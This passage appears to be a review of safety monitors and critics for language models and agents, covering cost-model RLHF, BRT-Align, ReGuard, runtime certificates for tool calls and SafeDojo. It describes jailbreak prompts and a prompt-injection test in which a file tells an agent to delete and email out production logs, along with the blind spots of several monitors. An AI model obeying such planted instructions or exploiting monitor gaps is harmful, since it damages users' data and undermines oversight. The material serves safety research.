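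Pandit and colleagues also blame the ranking term. In their example, five replies give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so they argue that the rankings overwhelm the labels and can push a safe reply's cost above zero. But this isn't inevitable, because costs of −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5 would rank five safe replies and still classify them all correctly. Dai and colleagues' formula also counts both replies' labels in every comparison, so adding comparisons doesn't reduce the labels' weight. A network with limited capacity could still misclassify some replies as training improves its rankings.

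On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe replies and Safe RLHF gave 22. However, the grades came from the same cost model that CS-RLHF had been trained to satisfy. People who compared replies to 1,172 prompts preferred CS-RLHF for harmlessness about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. The "certifiable" part of the method limits the average predicted cost, so it doesn't certify that any particular reply is harmless.

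### Predicting offensive text from internal states

As a language model generates text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) trained a critic to predict from these hidden states whether a reply would become offensive. Their method, BRT-Align, adapts the worst-margin score from reachability analysis.

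A classifier trained on tweets estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive, and the margin is 0.5 minus that probability. The language model always picks its most likely next token, so each prompt has only one continuation. The critic predicts the lowest margin along that continuation, and a prediction of zero or less triggers a warning. Karnik and Bansal trained one version of the critic with the discounted update and another that gives every partial reply the margin of the finished reply.

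The table shows the errors for Llama 2 7B's replies. The two comparison methods, SAP and RE-Control, also treat text generation as a system to be controlled.

| Monitor | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| BRT-Align, discounted update | 1.5% | 25.0% |
| BRT-Align, final margin | 4.0% | 16.0% |
| SAP | 0% | 99.5% |
| RE-Control | 100% | 0% |

The comparison methods barely distinguished the two classes, so they are weak baselines. A different threshold might have improved them. BRT-Align clearly learned something useful, but false alarms would be common in practice. In one test dataset, 4% of Llama's replies were offensive, so at the error rates in the table, only about 14% of the discounted version's warnings would be correct.

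The discounted version usually raised its first correct warning between the 7th and 12th token of the reply, earlier than the other version. These positions don't show how many tokens remained before the offensive words. Discounting can also hide a distant failure in language models, as it does for robots. With the paper's γ of 0.99, even an exact critic would miss a reply that turns offensive only at its last token if that token is at least 69 steps away.

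BRT-Align can also steer the model by trying small random changes to the hidden state and keeping the one with the highest score. Steering made between 54% and 85% of otherwise offensive replies inoffensive, depending on the language model. The replies often became less coherent, and one included a request to imagine being in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm". The tweet classifier supplied both the training signal and the final grades, so these figures measure only the offensive language it recognises, and polite instructions for a crime could pass. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that the method needs broader definitions of harm.

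Two monitors make similar predictions. *ForeSight* (2026) uses the hidden states after the first token to estimate whether the finished reply will be harmful, with labels from an external evaluator. *AERIC* (2026) predicts whether harmful text will begin within a short horizon. Both use hidden states instead of only the visible words, but their labels still come from judgements of text.

### Learning from consequences

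In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that a safety critic for an AI agent should learn from the outcomes of the agent's actions. Their system, ReGuard, is a small language model that reads a text description of the situation and predicts the smallest safety margin the agent will reach. In a simulated driving task, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. If the predicted margin for a proposed action is zero or less, ReGuard replaces the action with one from its own fallback policy.

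The table shows how each policy performed when it controlled the car throughout, and how accurately it judged actions.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% | 8% | 98% |

ReGuard drove nearly as well as the policy with exact positions, but it accepted 44% of unsafe actions. Pandya and colleagues attribute this to its critic, which overestimates how well the fallback policy can recover. Error rates are not directly comparable across rows, because an action counts as safe only if that row's own recovery policy avoids failure afterwards. GPT-5 also had no training for this task.

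A further test shows why a monitor needs to predict failures early. The researchers trained a monitor to recognise actions that cause a failure at the next step, and paired it with a recovery policy that reached the goal 82% of the time when it drove alone. The pair did little better than the unprotected agent because the monitor intervened too late. ReGuard improved the success rate of all three language models it protected, without being retrained for each one.

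Results were less clear in a shopping task, where an agent could remove five items to get a cart under $50. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. ReGuard also needs a simulator to predict the consequences of actions, which many real tasks lack.

### Tool calls with a defined failure

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, avoid both the disputed labels and the huge action space. They reduce the conversation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files, and the actions to a short list of tool calls. Failure means that a specified irreversible call has occurred. Software then computes the risk within k calls:

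V_k(s) = max over permitted calls of [max over plausible outcomes of E[V_(k−1)(s′)]]

A failed state has a risk of 1. The first maximum assumes the language model always picks the most dangerous permitted call. The second uses the worst outcome probabilities consistent with logs of earlier runs. The software forbids calls until the total risk is within a set tolerance. The limit then applies, with a stated confidence, to any language model behind the filter.

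Baheri and Wei tested this in a simulated file system with a tolerance of 5% over ten calls. In 30% of runs, on average, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Six language-model setups and one scripted agent each did 150 runs. The share of unsafe runs ranged from 0% to 84.7% without the filter, and none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe with it. For one model, 31 of 39 attacks succeeded without the filter and none with it, while the model's task success rate stayed at 55.3%.

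The treatment of missing data was essential because the logs contained no examples of the dangerous sequences. A filter that treated unseen outcomes as impossible certified a risk of zero, but an adversarial agent still caused harm in every test. The robust filter treated unseen outcomes as possible and forbade only 4.2% of the combinations of state and call.

The guarantee depends on engineers choosing the right facts and listing every possible result of each call. They can use logs to find a missing fact, but not to prove that the list of facts is complete. It would be much harder to find a short list of facts that determines whether a reply to a user is harmful.

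### SafeDojo: separate scores in a simulated future

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains such a model inside a world model that predicts video of what the robot will see. One network scores the predicted images for progress on the task. Another, the safety head, uses the current latent state and the proposed actions to estimate the probability that the robot will touch an obstacle at each of the next eight steps.

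The safety head covers only those eight steps, so SafeDojo looks further ahead by continuing the run in the world model. It averages the 16 highest contact probabilities in each imagined run and adjusts a multiplier to keep this average below 0.2. Training on imagined runs avoids real collisions, but the safety head first had to learn from recorded simulator runs, half of which contained collisions.

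The table gives results for simulated tasks with obstacles near the target, which all the methods trained on, and for new layouts with obstacles along the robot's path. A safe success means completing the task without touching an obstacle.

| Method | Success, training layouts | Safe success, training layouts | Safe success, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe demonstrations | 52.1% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
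| SafeVLA, cost limit without a world model | 54.3% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 49.6% |

SafeDojo was clearly better on the training layouts, but its lead over SafeVLA disappeared on the new ones. In a small test on a real robot, it had the best averages across five tasks, completing 76% of runs and 70% without contact.

The safety head ranked contact steps above safe ones 91% to 97% of the time on held-out imagined runs. These figures don't give its error rates at any threshold. In one task, the average predicted cost with the chosen settings was 0.10, half the training limit, but about a fifth of the successful runs involved contact.

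In the same task, removing the safety head reduced safe successes from 48% to 38%, which supports estimating contact risk separately. SafeDojo did not compare the safety head with a network trained on a single mixed score. Holding the multiplier constant lowered safe successes only slightly, to 46%, and raised overall success from 60% to 68%. Raising the multiplier's starting value from 0.2 to 0.6 cut safe successes from 58% to 26%, a larger drop than removing the safety head caused.
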